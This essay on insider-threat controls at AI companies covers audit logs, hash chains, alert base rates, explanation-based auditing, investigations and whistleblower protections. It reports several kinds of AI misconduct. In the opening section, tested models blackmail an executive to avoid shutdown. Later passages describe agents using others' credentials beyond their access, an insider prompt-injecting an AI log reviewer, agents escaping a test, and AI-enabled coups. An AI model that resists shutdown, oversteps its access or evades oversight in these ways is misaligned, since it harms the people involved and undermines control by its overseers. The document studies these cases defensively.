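An AI agent working under an engineer's account can usually read whatever she has left there, including old messages and saved tokens. In 2025 Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* tested how models might use private information they found in this way. The researchers invented a company, gave a model control of an e-mail account there, and gave it the goal of promoting American industrial competitiveness. Messages in the account revealed that an executive planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. that day and that he was having an affair.

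The researchers tested 16 models from several companies. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta did so in 80%. Telling the models not to use personal information this way made blackmail less frequent but did not eliminate it.

The experiment shows that the models could pick out a damaging private fact from routine e-mail and work out whom it would hurt. Its figures don't estimate how often an agent would blackmail someone at a real company, because the researchers deliberately put the affair and the shutdown in the same small set of messages and left the model few other ways to protect its goal. They knew of no such case in real use.

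Later training greatly reduced this behaviour in tests. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models to give good advice on ethical dilemmas, and the models' own misconduct in a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training directly on cases like those in the test also improved the test score, but not the results of separate audits. A good score on the blackmail scenario alone is therefore weak evidence that a model will handle private information well elsewhere. Executives can avoid relying on the model's behaviour by keeping private matters out of work e-mail.

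Credentials are a more immediate problem, because agents have used them during ordinary work. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model published in February 2026, described cases in which the model lacked the access it needed for a task and used someone else's credential instead of asking. The card for Mythos Preview, from April, reported that early versions had looked for credentials and in several cases reached services that Anthropic had chosen not to give them. The models were generally trying to finish what a user had asked for. Anthropic called such actions rare, but if an agent misused a credential in one task in 100,000, a company that ran 50,000 tasks a day would average one case every two days.

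The log may then show the wrong person, as it did when Norwegian hospital staff borrowed each other's passwords. A reviewer would see the action under the name of the token's owner and might suspect that person of misconduct. The company can avoid most of this by running each agent under its own account, on a machine with no personal files and only the credentials the task requires. This is less convenient than letting an agent work in an engineer's usual environment, where everything it might need is already available.

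### A clean-up routine

The engineer could have avoided leaving several traces by working in a folder created for the task and excluded from backups, and letting her tools fetch passwords from the credential store. At the end of the session, she should spend about five minutes on the following steps.

1. **Copies.** Delete exported files, including any on her own machine.
2. **Tokens.** Sign out of each tool in a way that cancels its token. Deleting the settings file alone can leave the token working.
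3. **Passwords.** Replace any password that she typed into a command or pasted into a message, and then remove the text.
4. **Links.** Close every sharing link. If one has to stay open, record its owner, its purpose and an end date.
5. **Messages.** Replace users' text in chat channels with the number of the fault report.
6. **Leftovers.** Note in the original request anything she couldn't remove and where it is.

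At five minutes each, 1,500 sessions a year would take 125 hours. People in a hurry will skip some steps, so the company should automate what it can. Software can empty task folders after 24 hours and block messages that contain a recognisable key. It can also search storage accounts for large exports that nobody has opened for a month.

Staff also need to know what they must not delete. An engineer who clears her command history may only be tidying up, but a thief would do the same, and an investigator may later need the file. Under the routine, she should therefore report any password in the history and have the security team remove that line. If a court or an investigator has ordered the company to preserve records, the company must also stop deleting those records automatically.

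Even a careful clean-up leaves some copies behind. Backups made before the administrator deleted the files remain until they expire. Colleagues may have saved the message she edited, and a notification may have sent its original text to their phones. Her question to the AI assistant stays in the employer's records, and an outside supplier may hold a copy of the error log. If a link was ever public, strangers may have downloaded the files without leaving any sign.

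The company can make surviving copies of credentials useless by issuing new credentials. It can't do this for users' conversations, so the number the administrator exports matters more than how well she cleans up. If 20 failed conversations would have been enough to find the fault, exporting 300 put 280 conversations into the backups unnecessarily.

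## Keeping an audit log and reviewing it

An engineer who exports 300 conversations when 20 would do probably means no harm, but her company will learn about it only if it has an audit log that she can't erase. Storing the log is cheap, but reviewing it is hard because a large company's staff and software can add millions of entries a day, nearly all of which describe ordinary work.

### What one entry should contain

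The log might record her export like this.

| Field | Example entry | What a reviewer can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Person | M. Reyes, engineer, own account | Whether she was on duty |
| Action | Exported 300 conversations; succeeded | Whether the task needed so large an export |
| Object | Conversation store, region 2; numbers in list 5521 | Whose conversations they were |
| Time | 2026-11-12, 11:05:41.208 UTC (3:05 a.m. in California) | Whether her access was still open |
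| Route | Administration machine 31, session 77A2, storage tool | Whether someone used her credential from elsewhere |
| Reason | "Long chats fail; need examples to reproduce the fault" | Whether the export fits the stated purpose |
| Linked ticket | Fault report 48213; access request 9127 | Whether the fault was real and who approved the access |

Most of these fields come from government guidance. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue from the US standards agency, requires each record to establish what happened, when and where it happened, its source, its outcome and who was involved. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Best practices for event logging and threat detection* (2024), written with agencies from eight other countries, adds the exact command and a unique number for each event. It also recommends a single time standard,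 because investigators can't put events in order if the machines' clocks differ. A company that reviews its own staff also needs to record a reason and a ticket, which neither list includes.

The person field has to identify a human being, even if several engineers share an account or an AI agent did the work. The log should also include failed attempts, because an employee who tries to open 40 locked folders in an hour may need to be asked why, even if every attempt failed.

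Where staff can search for people, the log should include the search terms they use. NIST lists this among its controls for personal data. Search terms such as "Master Bedroom" would have revealed the Ring employee's purpose sooner than a count of the videos he opened.

Companies often delete logs too soon. The Australian Cyber Security Centre says that an organisation can take up to 18 months to discover an incident and that default storage periods are "often insufficient". Ten million one-kilobyte entries a day would add up to 7.3 terabytes over two years, which is very little storage for an AI company.

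### How a chain of hashes reveals a deletion

An administrator who has done something wrong may try to delete the entry that shows it. Chaining the entries together makes the deletion visible. Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so its own hash depends on the whole log up to that point:

hash of entry *n* = H(text of entry *n*, hash of entry *n* − 1)

Here H is the function that computes the hash. The table shows three entries, with the hashes shortened to four characters.

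| Entry | Text | Hash of previous entry | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | Reyes exports 300 conversations | 9c41 | 5e07 |
| 102 | Reyes copies the export to another machine | 5e07 | b3d8 |
| 103 | Chen restarts a server | b3d8 | 12fa |

If Reyes removes entry 102, entry 103 still contains b3d8, but the entry now before it has the hash 5e07. Software that checks the chain will find the mismatch. Changing one word of entry 102 also causes a mismatch, because it changes the entry's hash. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) described an early log with this kind of protection. An attacker who captured the machine could not secretly change the entries written before the capture.

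A hash chain alone does not stop someone who controls the whole log from changing it undetected. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a system for screening genetic designs, reports this weakness in the system's own log. An administrator can delete the newest entries and leave a shorter but valid chain, or rewrite the log from any point and recompute every later hash. The remedy is to regularly send the latest hash and the number of entries to somebody the administrators don't control. If the company does this every hour, an administrator can secretly remove at most the last hour of entries.

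Checking a very long log need not take much work. Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* assumes that whoever keeps the log may be dishonest. Outside auditors can demand proof that a particular entry is still there, and that today's log is consistent with the one they saw before. Arranging hashes of the entries in a tree keeps each proof short. A proof for a log of a billion entries takes about 30 hashes, because the tree doubles in width at each level and 30 doublings give a little more than a billion.

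None of this helps if the system never writes the entry. When a flag switched off logging for Anthropic's contractors, a chained log would have passed every check because the chain would have had no gap. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) describes a stricter design for AI agents, in which the system allows an action only after safely storing the record. But a full disk on the log server could then prevent an engineer from repairing the chatbot. An AI company could accept that risk for access to model weights and users' conversations, where a delay does little harm, and keep a second log for urgent server repairs. In either case, somebody should get an alert within seconds when logging stops.

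### Who controls the log

Administrators should not be able to change the log of their own work. NIST warns that privileged users who are being audited may block the logging or alter the records. It suggests giving only a few privileged users authority over the log, storing it on a physically separate system, and requiring two people to approve any deletion. The company can rotate the approvers so that the same two don't always work together. NIST also describes using write-once discs for the most important entries.

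In the company with 200 engineers, every engineer would send entries to the log, but none could delete them. A team of perhaps three would run the log and have no access to the weights, the training clusters or users' conversations. They could still hide each other's mistakes, so the record of their own actions should go to another team or an outside firm.

A start-up with 30 staff may have nobody to spare for keeping the log, but it can pay a cloud provider to do it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) points out that CloudTrail, Amazon's logging service, provides hashes for checking the log but requires customers to trust Amazon. That is reasonable for a start-up worried about its own engineers, but not for one that needs to rely on the log in a dispute with Amazon.

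### Keeping passwords and users' text out

An audit log can easily become another copy of the data it protects. The Home Office's *Securing application logging* (2023), guidance for programmers at the British interior ministry, advises logging chosen fields instead of whole objects. An object that is safe to log now may later gain a field for the user's email address, and the software will then log the address without anyone having decided that it should. Like an error log, the audit log should record the conversation's number instead of users' text.

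The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends recording commands in full, because a reviewer who sees only the word "copy" can't tell what the engineer copied or where it went. But a command may contain a password, and scanning software won't catch every password. The log therefore needs strict limits on who can read it as well as who can change it.

Staff can type anything into the reason field. OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes security advice for programmers, recommends removing line breaks and similar characters from logged text. Otherwise an employee could type a reason whose second line looks like a separate, innocent entry.

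### Why most people an alarm flags are innocent

A company can't read ten million log entries a day, so it uses software to flag suspicious staff. Suppose five of its 5,000 staff are misusing their access, and the software catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. On average, it would flag about 50 innocent people and four or five who are misusing their access.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
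|---|---|---|---|
| Misusing access | 4.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Not misusing access | 49.95 | 4,945.05 | 4,995 |
| Total | 54.45 | 4,945.55 | 5,000 |

Of about 54 people flagged, only 4.5 are guilty, or 8%. The share is this low because there are 999 honest employees for each dishonest one, so even a small error rate flags many more honest people than dishonest ones. A manager who hears that the system is "90% accurate" and assumes that a flagged engineer is probably guilty is mistaken, since there is about a 92% chance that the engineer is innocent.

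Catching more of the guilty hardly improves this, since even a detector that caught all five would be right about only 9% of the people it flagged. For half of those flagged to be guilty, the company would have to cut the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.09%. If it flagged people only when a second, independent detector with the same error rates agreed, 89% of those flagged would be guilty, but it would miss about one of the five. Real detectors are seldom independent, however, because the same innocent work can trigger several of them. An engineer repairing an outage at 3 a.m. works at an odd hour, uses administrative tools and may export a lot of data. The Australian Cyber Security Centre lists all three as warning signs but notes that each can be legitimate.

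False alarms also add up. If the company runs the original detector every week and the mistakes fall on staff at random each time, it will flag about 41% of its honest staff at least once a year (1 − 0.99⁵²). In practice, the same on-call engineers would probably be flagged repeatedly, which is worse for them and tempts reviewers to ignore alerts about them.

### Random checks

A company can also review a random sample of accesses. If it reviews 5% of all accesses and an employee has made 20 improper ones, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. An employee who makes only one improper access has a 95% chance of escaping review. For someone like the Ring employee, who watched thousands of recordings, that chance would be practically zero.

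To raise the chance of catching the employee with 20 improper accesses to 95%, the company would have to check about 14% of all accesses. This assumes that reviewers recognise every improper access they check. If they miss half of them, checking 5% of accesses gives only a 40% chance of catching the employee, so giving reviewers the linked ticket and enough time may help as much as a bigger sample.

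Random checks can find misuse that alarms miss, because an alarm detects only the kinds of misuse its designers expected, and staff who know its rules can stay below its limits. Random checks are useful even when they catch nobody, because they let reviewers estimate how common misuse is. If reviewers carefully check 1,000 randomly chosen accesses and find nothing improper, the true share of improper accesses is probably below 0.3%. The staff whose work is sampled must not be able to predict or influence which accesses are chosen.

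### Setting aside accesses with a known reason

Reviewers can save most of their time by first setting aside the accesses that the company's other records explain. Fabbri and LeFevre (2011), in *Explanation-Based Auditing*, developed this method for hospitals, where it is often impractical to decide in advance who may open which patient's record. If Alice had an appointment with Dr Dave, for example, the appointment explains why he opened her record, and software can look for such links without asking him.

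An explanation, in their sense, is a path through the hospital's database that starts at the patient and ends at the employee who opened the record. "Alice had an appointment" is not enough, because it doesn't lead to Dr Dave in particular. A general form of such a path, which can account for many accesses, is called a template. The simplest one requires two matches:

- the patient in the log is the patient in an appointment
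- the doctor in that appointment is the employee in the log

An administrator could write templates by hand, but Fabbri and LeFevre also devised an algorithm that finds them.

1. Start at the patient field in the log and list the tables that also contain patients, such as appointments or X-ray orders.
2. Extend each path by one permitted link, for example from the doctor in an appointment to that doctor's department.
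3. Count the log entries that fit the longer path, and discard it if it fits fewer than a set share, which was 1% in their test.
4. If the path has reached the employee in the log, save it as a template.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the paths reach a set maximum length.

A path can safely be discarded as soon as it falls below 1%, because each further link can only reduce the number of entries that fit.

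The researchers tested the method on one week of records from the University of Michigan Health System, with about 4.5 million accesses by 12,000 staff to the records of 124,000 patients. Appointments usually named only the doctor, so the software could not link the patient to the nurses who worked with that doctor. They therefore grouped staff who tended to open the same patients' records, and counted a patient's appointment with one member of a group as an explanation for another member's access to that patient's record.

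| Reasons the software accepted | Accesses it examined | Share explained |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment, visit or document involving that employee, or an earlier access by the same employee | All | 90% |
| The same without earlier accesses | First accesses only | 11% |
| All four reasons plus groups of colleagues | All, on the seventh day | Over 94% |
| The longest templates the algorithm found, which use groups and more kinds of record | First accesses only, on the seventh day | 73% |

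The 94% figure is less impressive than it looks, because most of it comes from people returning to records they had opened before. If a nurse snoops on a neighbour's record on Monday and opens it again on Tuesday, the software will accept the second visit as explained. A company using the method should accept an earlier access as a reason only if that access was itself explained.

Using groups of colleagues to explain accesses produces some false explanations. To measure how many, Fabbri and LeFevre mixed the real log with an equal number of fake accesses, each pairing a random employee with a random patient. With one set of groups, about 93% of the first accesses that the software explained were real. When they added laboratory, medication and X-ray records, the figure fell to 66%. Real snooping is probably harder to distinguish from legitimate access than these random pairs are, since people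 tend to look up colleagues and relatives, who may well be patients of a coworker.

Even with a 94% success rate, 6% of the 4.5 million weekly accesses, or 270,000, would be left to review. At a minute each, they would occupy more than 110 people full time, so the hospital would still need random checks or some kind of ranking. One alternative is to compare each employee's behaviour with that of similar colleagues. *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes a 2014 method of this type, which showed promise but relied on old data from a single site and ignored the time of day. Fabbri and LeFevre argue that their approach is better at catching a normally well-behaved employee who looks up one celebrity, because it assesses each access rather than the employee's overall behaviour.

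### Using the method on AI conversations

The method should suit an AI company's conversation store better than it suits a hospital. Staff normally have no connection with the users whose chats they open, and the company can require a case or a ticket before anyone opens a chat. A template for abuse reviewers would require that the logged conversation belongs to a case, that the company assigned the case to the person who opened the conversation, and that the case was open at the time.

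Suppose staff open 1,200 conversations a day. Abuse cases account for 1,000 of them, customer complaints for 120 and fault reports for 50. That leaves 30 without an explanation, or 2.5%. At five minutes each, one person could check all 30 in two and a half hours.

The templates should accept only cases that software or another person opened, because a reviewer who can open a case and then read the chat can invent a reason for reading it. A fault report is also a weak reason, because it explains why Reyes needed some failed conversations but not why she took those 300. The software could accept up to 20 conversations for each fault report and send larger requests to a person. A good reason for access doesn't rule out misuse afterwards. At Tesla, staff shared pictures that the company had asked them to label, so every access would have had a good explanation.

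Matching each logged access to a reason works much less well for research. When a researcher loads a model at midnight to test an idea, there is no scheduled event, such as an appointment, to explain the access. The reason "works on this project" would cover nearly everything the researcher does there, including the early stages of a theft. For weights and clusters, a company has to rely more on approvals, limits on copying and checks by project leaders.

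Fabbri and LeFevre originally wanted to show the explanations to patients, who could then complain about any access that looked wrong. An AI company could do the same for its users, with a line such as "A safety reviewer opened this chat because software flagged it." The user is usually best placed to notice that a former partner who works at the company has been reading their chats. The company would have to delay the notice when a user was under investigation.

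### A warning email at a hospital

A simple warning may stop much casual snooping. Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022), in *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access*, published in JAMA Network Open, studied a large academic medical centre between January and July 2018. Its monitoring system flagged 444 employees who had opened the record of a patient they were not treating. The centre chose 219 of them at random and emailed them on the night they were flagged, but did not email the other 225. In the email, the centre told employees that its system had identified an access with no known work purpose, and that unauthorised access violates privacy.

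| | Warned | Not warned |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 219 | 225 |
| Employees who did it again | 4 (2%) | 90 (40%) |
| Further improper accesses | 4 | 326 |

The centre postponed all discipline until the trial ended, so punishment can't account for the difference. The 90 repeat offenders who received no warning looked again an average of 3.6 times each. In 313 of these 326 cases, they returned to the same patient's record, so a template that counts earlier access as a reason for later access would wrongly classify those cases as explained.

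The paper calls the trial "nonrandomized" although it describes a random selection. Its account of the statistics mentions a comparison of hospitals' Medicaid costs, which is unrelated to email warnings and seems to be left over from another article. One of the three authors worked for Protenus, which sells software for monitoring access to patient records. None of this could easily explain the difference between 40% and 2%, but it is a reason to repeat the trial at another hospital. The monitoring system also counted only what it detected, so it may have missed warned staff who asked a colleague to look up records for them.

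The result probably carries over to support agents and abuse reviewers at an AI company, who might be just as tempted to look up someone they know, but it is weak evidence about theft. Most of the hospital's repeat offenders seem to have been curious about one person, and learning that somebody had noticed was enough to stop them. An engineer stealing model weights needs to succeed only once, and a warning email would alert them to an investigation. A company should therefore send automatic warnings about suspicious access to conversations, but have a person review anything involving weights before a warning is sent.

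The hospital's flags were also more accurate than most companies' would be. The researchers report that later checks confirmed every flagged access was a real breach. With the detector described earlier, about 50 of 54 emails would go to innocent people, so the emails should ask what the access was for instead of announcing a violation.

### Anthropic's plan for central records

Anthropic wants to apply this kind of review to its AI development as a whole. Its safety roadmap sets a target of 1 January 2027 for moving toward an "eyes on everything" state, in which it would keep central records of all its critical AI development activities and use AI to analyse them for security threats and concerning behaviour by insiders, including its own AI models. Its reasons include preventing theft and making sure that neither people nor models have tampered with training.

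AI review makes sense at this scale. A person spending ten seconds on each entry would need almost 28,000 hours to read one day's log of ten million entries. A model could also check the reason, the ticket and the commands together, and flag an engineer who said she was fixing a server but spent an hour in the folder for an unreleased model. Conventional alarms would miss that because they mostly compare numbers with limits.

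Anthropic has not published results from reviewing staff in this way, but it has reported on a related check. For a time, it checked a representative sample of the data and rewards used in the later stages of training against its constitution, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The process found nothing that existing reviews weren't already catching, and Anthropic stopped running it routinely. A recent repeat on a sample of training data again flagged nothing.

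That could mean there was nothing more to find, or that the process missed something. A company can test for this by planting improper accesses in the log. If it plants 100 and the AI reviewer finds 90, the reviewer probably catches between 82% and 95% of accesses of that kind. Anthropic's update does not mention any such test. Without one, a clean report from an AI reviewer is weak evidence that staff are behaving well.

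The roadmap reports a stronger result for a different task. Between April and September 2026, Anthropic paid outsiders to find ways past its filters for biological weapons, and it later gave an automated system the same problems. The system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons, in one or two days instead of weeks or months. This doesn't guarantee success at reviewing access logs, because it is easy to check whether an attack on a filter worked, but deciding whether an engineer had a good reason to open a folder often takes judgement.

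The target date could also slip. Anthropic moved the deadline for part of its research on extreme security from May to September 2026 so that staff could work on something else. It has not publicly defined "critical" activities, so it is hard for outsiders to tell whether the company has met the goal.

### Staff privacy, a single target and mistakes by the AI reviewer

A complete record of development work also reveals details of people's lives. Even without any text, it shows when each person starts work, how long their breaks are and when their habits change. A manager might guess from this that someone is ill or looking for another job. NIST warns that patterns and times of use can reveal personal information. In the log, an employee who gathers documents to report a safety problem to a regulator may also look the same as someone stealing them.

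A company can reduce this harm and still keep the log. It can leave office tools out of the central record and, as with users' conversations, hide names until a second person agrees to reveal them. According to NIST's guidance, organisations generally combine logs with records of matters such as harassment only when they already suspect someone and have taken legal advice. Adding personnel files without such suspicion, in the hope of better predictions, would mostly produce more false alarms, because poor performance reviews are common among honest staff.

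Collecting logs in one place also gives attackers a better target. The Australian Cyber Security Centre gives this warning about the systems that analyse central logs, and adds that they can become a single point of failure. It still recommends central collection, because attackers who break into a machine often delete the log stored there. It advises companies to put the central store on a separate network and keep backups. Leaving out passwords and users' text also limits what a thief could learn, though the logs would still show who can reach the weights and when those people usually work.

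An AI reviewer will miss some entries it should flag and flag some it shouldn't, and it will make more of these mistakes as the number of entries grows. If it wrongly flags one entry in 100,000, ten million entries a day will produce 100 false alarms. Insiders can also try to influence it with a reason such as "security team has already approved this, no review needed", which might cause it to skip the entry. Removing line breaks doesn't prevent this, so the reviewer should check claims of approval against the approval records. Using the same model to do the work and review it is also risky because it may overlook its own typical errors. A different or newer model may notice more, as Opus 4.7 did with the bug in Claude Code.

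These weaknesses are a reason to use the AI to prioritize log entries for review and leave their interpretation to people. Reviewers should also read a small random sample of the entries the AI marked as harmless, because otherwise nobody would discover what it tends to miss.

### Theft that leaves no record

Some thefts never appear in a log of copied files. In February 2026, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California announced charges against three engineers who had worked on mobile processors (*Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*). All three are presumed innocent. Prosecutors allege that two of them moved confidential files out of Google while they worked there. Google's security systems detected one engineer's activity, and the company withdrew her access in August 2023. She then allegedly signed a statement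 that she had shared nothing outside the company.

If the account is right, monitoring worked at that point, but only after hundreds of files had been transferred. Prosecutors say that she and her husband, who worked for another technology company, then spent months capturing confidential material from both companies without transferring files from a work system. Google could not have logged any of this, because its documents were already on the couple's own devices. The husband's employer might have had a record of him opening its documents, but if they were part of his job, explanation-based auditing would have set those entries aside.

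Conversations leave even less of a record. In the OpenAI case, staff found the recording device in the room, and no file access log could have shown which conversations it was meant to record. For a company worried about this kind of theft, how many documents each person can open and who attends which meetings matter more than the log. An engineer who can open 50 sensitive documents can give away at most those 50, even if the log is incomplete.

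## Acting on a finding and showing outsiders that the controls work

When a reviewer finds an access that no ticket or case explains, the company has to establish what happened without losing evidence or punishing somebody for doing their job. Most people flagged by an alarm are innocent, so an honest engineer should be able to go through an investigation without lasting harm.

### From a log entry to a decision

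The investigator preserves the records before anyone speaks to the employee. She copies the log entries, tickets and messages to storage that neither the employee nor the employee's manager can change, and stops any automatic deletion of the originals. If command histories are kept for a few weeks and error logs for a month, waiting six weeks for a meeting may leave her with little except the audit log. She should copy only what bears on the access in question, since BT's broad search of three months of Teams messages ended in two unfair dismissals.

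She then limits the employee's access according to what the company could still lose. Someone who is copying model weights may finish within hours, so the company should immediately end all their sessions and cancel their tokens. If a support agent may have read a chat they should not have, suspending their permission to open chats is enough. An employee who has to stay at home should receive full pay and written assurance that the leave is not a penalty.

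Next, the investigator shows the employee the entries, asks what the access was for and gives them a day or two to answer, because few people remember why they opened a file seven weeks ago. If the employee can no longer use their account, the investigator has to fetch the records they ask for, including any that might clear them.

The company should judge intent and harm separately. The flag that switched off filters for Anthropic's contractors created a serious danger with no sign of malice, while a thief who is stopped by a bandwidth cap may do no damage. A manager who did not run the investigation should choose the response, after checking what the company did in similar cases. Finally, the company narrows the permission that allowed the access and looks for other accounts that have it, because if it only dismisses the employee, their successor will inherit the same permission.

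### A reported mistake and a discovered pattern

Suppose an engineer named Osei has two hours' approved access to repair a login fault. His sister texts him that she can't use her chatbot account. He looks up her account, sees that her last payment failed and tells her. The next morning he reports the lookup to the security team, as the model rule requires.

In about 20 minutes, the investigator finds one query in the log, which returned the account's payment status and no conversations, and no earlier look-ups of the account. Osei keeps his access. His manager records the breach and reminds him that his sister could have contacted customer support. The company also finds that the repair tool lets engineers look up any account by e-mail address, so it limits the tool to the accounts named in the fault report.

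The mild response encourages staff to report their own mistakes. If the company reviews 5% of accesses at random, Osei would have had a 95% chance of escaping notice by keeping quiet. An employee who cared only about avoiding punishment would report a mistake only if the penalty for doing so was less than a twentieth of the penalty for concealing it. If the penalty for concealment is 40 hours' unpaid suspension, a twentieth is two hours, about the length of a training course. Most people are more honest than this, but a company that punishes reported and concealed mistakes equally will hear about fewer of them.

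In the second case, software that matches accesses to reasons finds that Varga, an abuse reviewer, has opened one user's chats 14 times in nine weeks. Two of these accesses were for a case the company assigned to him, and the other 12 have no explanation. A random check of 5% of accesses would have had only a 46% chance of including any of the 12.

The investigator copies the log and suspends Varga's access to conversations. She looks for innocent causes before she speaks to him. A browser that reopens old tabs would produce an entry at the start of each shift, but these entries were made at different times around lunch. Varga says he was following up the old case, but the case closed in the first week and he wrote no notes on any later visit.

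The company may never learn why Varga did it, but he opened the user's chats 12 times without a case, which breaks the rule whatever his motive and is too many times to be a slip. Dismissal is a proportionate response. The company should also tell the user that an employee opened her chats without a work reason, give her the dates and ask whether she fears anyone who works there, because she may recognise a danger that the company can't see. Then it should restrict reviewers to the conversations in their open cases and search the log for the same pattern among Varga's colleagues.

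### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety staff

OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety, is much harder to judge. The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissal on 1 October 2026. OpenAI said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). Early reports said that confidential information had gone to an outside safety organisation. Information Age's *OpenAI researchers fired after sharing ‘sensitive’ safety data* (2026) cites a BBC report that the information included an external organisation's analysis of OpenAI's models.

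The three replied on 8 October with a four-page letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test in July and broke into another company's servers. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the evaluator that OpenAI had asked to audit the incident. Korbak wrote that talking to METR was his job, and said OpenAI had told him, though not in writing, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR.

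Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's e-mail. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it, but nobody did. She said she later opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive "within minutes". Balesni had been working across companies on keeping advanced models open to monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), which summarises the letter from TechCrunch's reporting, says it describes him as removing sensitive details before sharing material and having the support of board members and executives. All three denied leaking information to the press about models that are harder to monitor.

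OpenAI said on 9 October that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). A spokesperson described a pattern of misconduct that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator. An internal memo praised the three researchers for their contributions to safety and denied that the company had retaliated against them. The company did not directly answer TechCrunch's questions about which policies the researchers had broken.

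The public therefore doesn't know what information OpenAI meant, who received it or whether it did any harm. According to Bot Mutiny, no outside review of either account had appeared by 11 October. OpenAI may have good reasons for its silence, since describing the information could reveal it and former employees have a right to some privacy, but the silence also prevents outsiders from checking the accusation. The three also have their reputations to defend, and their letter is no more neutral than the company's statements.

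Wang's account would be the easiest to test. An independent reviewer could compare the grant of access, her request to the IT department, her message to the executive and the log of which e-mails she opened, probably within a day. If these records support her, the case resembles Osei's, and the company's failure to withdraw an old permission was a large part of the problem. If the log shows that she opened dozens of unrelated messages, the case looks more like Varga's. An expiry date on the permission could have prevented the dispute.

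Korbak's case depends on what OpenAI allowed him to give METR. According to the letter, the company's internal policies on the incident were still "being developed in real time". A company can avoid this uncertainty by agreeing in writing, before an evaluation starts, which kinds of material the evaluator may see and who can approve more. If staff share everything through one folder that logs each transfer, the company and the employee can later show what the evaluator received.

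The three dismissed employees fear that OpenAI will use their case to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors less access. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that they also worry about OpenAI retreating from a recent safety commitment, which the company denies. Separately, after the arrest over the recording device, researchers argued that AI companies need stricter controls on what employees can access (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026, *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem*). Such controls are compatible with outside evaluation only if staff know exactly what they may share.

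### Access rules and whistleblowers

Access rules can discourage whistleblowing even if nobody designed them to. Most evidence of a safety problem inside an AI company is confidential, so an employee who shows it to an outsider usually breaks a rule on sensitive information. The company can then punish the employee and cite only the breach. A court or a journalist will struggle to establish whether the real reason was the breach or the safety concern.

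*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and almost nobody is in a position to prove retaliation. The paper also notes that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, but many of the dangers that worry AI staff are still legal.

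California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, fills part of this gap. It protects certain employees who report company activities that they have reasonable cause to believe pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, even if those activities break no other law. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It also protects reports that the company has broken SB 53.

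The employee may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or a colleague with the authority to investigate. The company may not retaliate or use a policy or contract to prevent such a report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows in court that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must then show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons.

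However, the protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments that narrowed eligibility. A cluster administrator who found a concealed accident might not qualify, and a contractor probably would not.

The list of recipients also leaves out journalists and private safety groups. If Korbak gave METR more than OpenAI permitted, SB 53 probably did not protect him, though it might have if he had sent the same material to the attorney general. This is a serious gap, because METR has technical expertise that a state prosecutor's office may lack. But a company could hardly control confidential information if staff could lawfully send it to any group that called itself a safety organisation. A short list of approved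 evaluators would be a reasonable compromise.

A company should also state plainly in its access policy that staff need no permission to report a danger to a regulator. It can still forbid them to take model weights or users' chats. An employee can usually give the regulator a document's name and location instead of a copy, and the regulator can then demand the document from the company. This avoids a large export that would look like theft in the log, but it works only if the company can't quietly delete the document first.

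Before a company dismisses someone for mishandling information, it should check whether that person has raised a safety concern in the past year. If so, somebody outside their chain of command should review the evidence. If the company makes ten such dismissals a year and 5% of staff raise concerns, chance alone would produce one review every two years on average. A much higher rate would be a reason to look into retaliation.

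### People who can override the controls

The procedure assumes that the person under investigation can't stop it. Security staff may be able to switch off an alert or grant themselves access, and a chief executive can tell them to do so. A founder who controls most of the votes may also be able to replace the board. Few employees would refuse such a person's request for an unlogged account, and even fewer would investigate how that person used it.

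*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that powerful AI could turn this weakness into a danger to whole countries. Until now, anyone who wanted to seize power illegally has needed many helpers, such as soldiers, officials and engineers, any of whom could refuse or warn others. AI systems that can do the helpers' work would remove this check.

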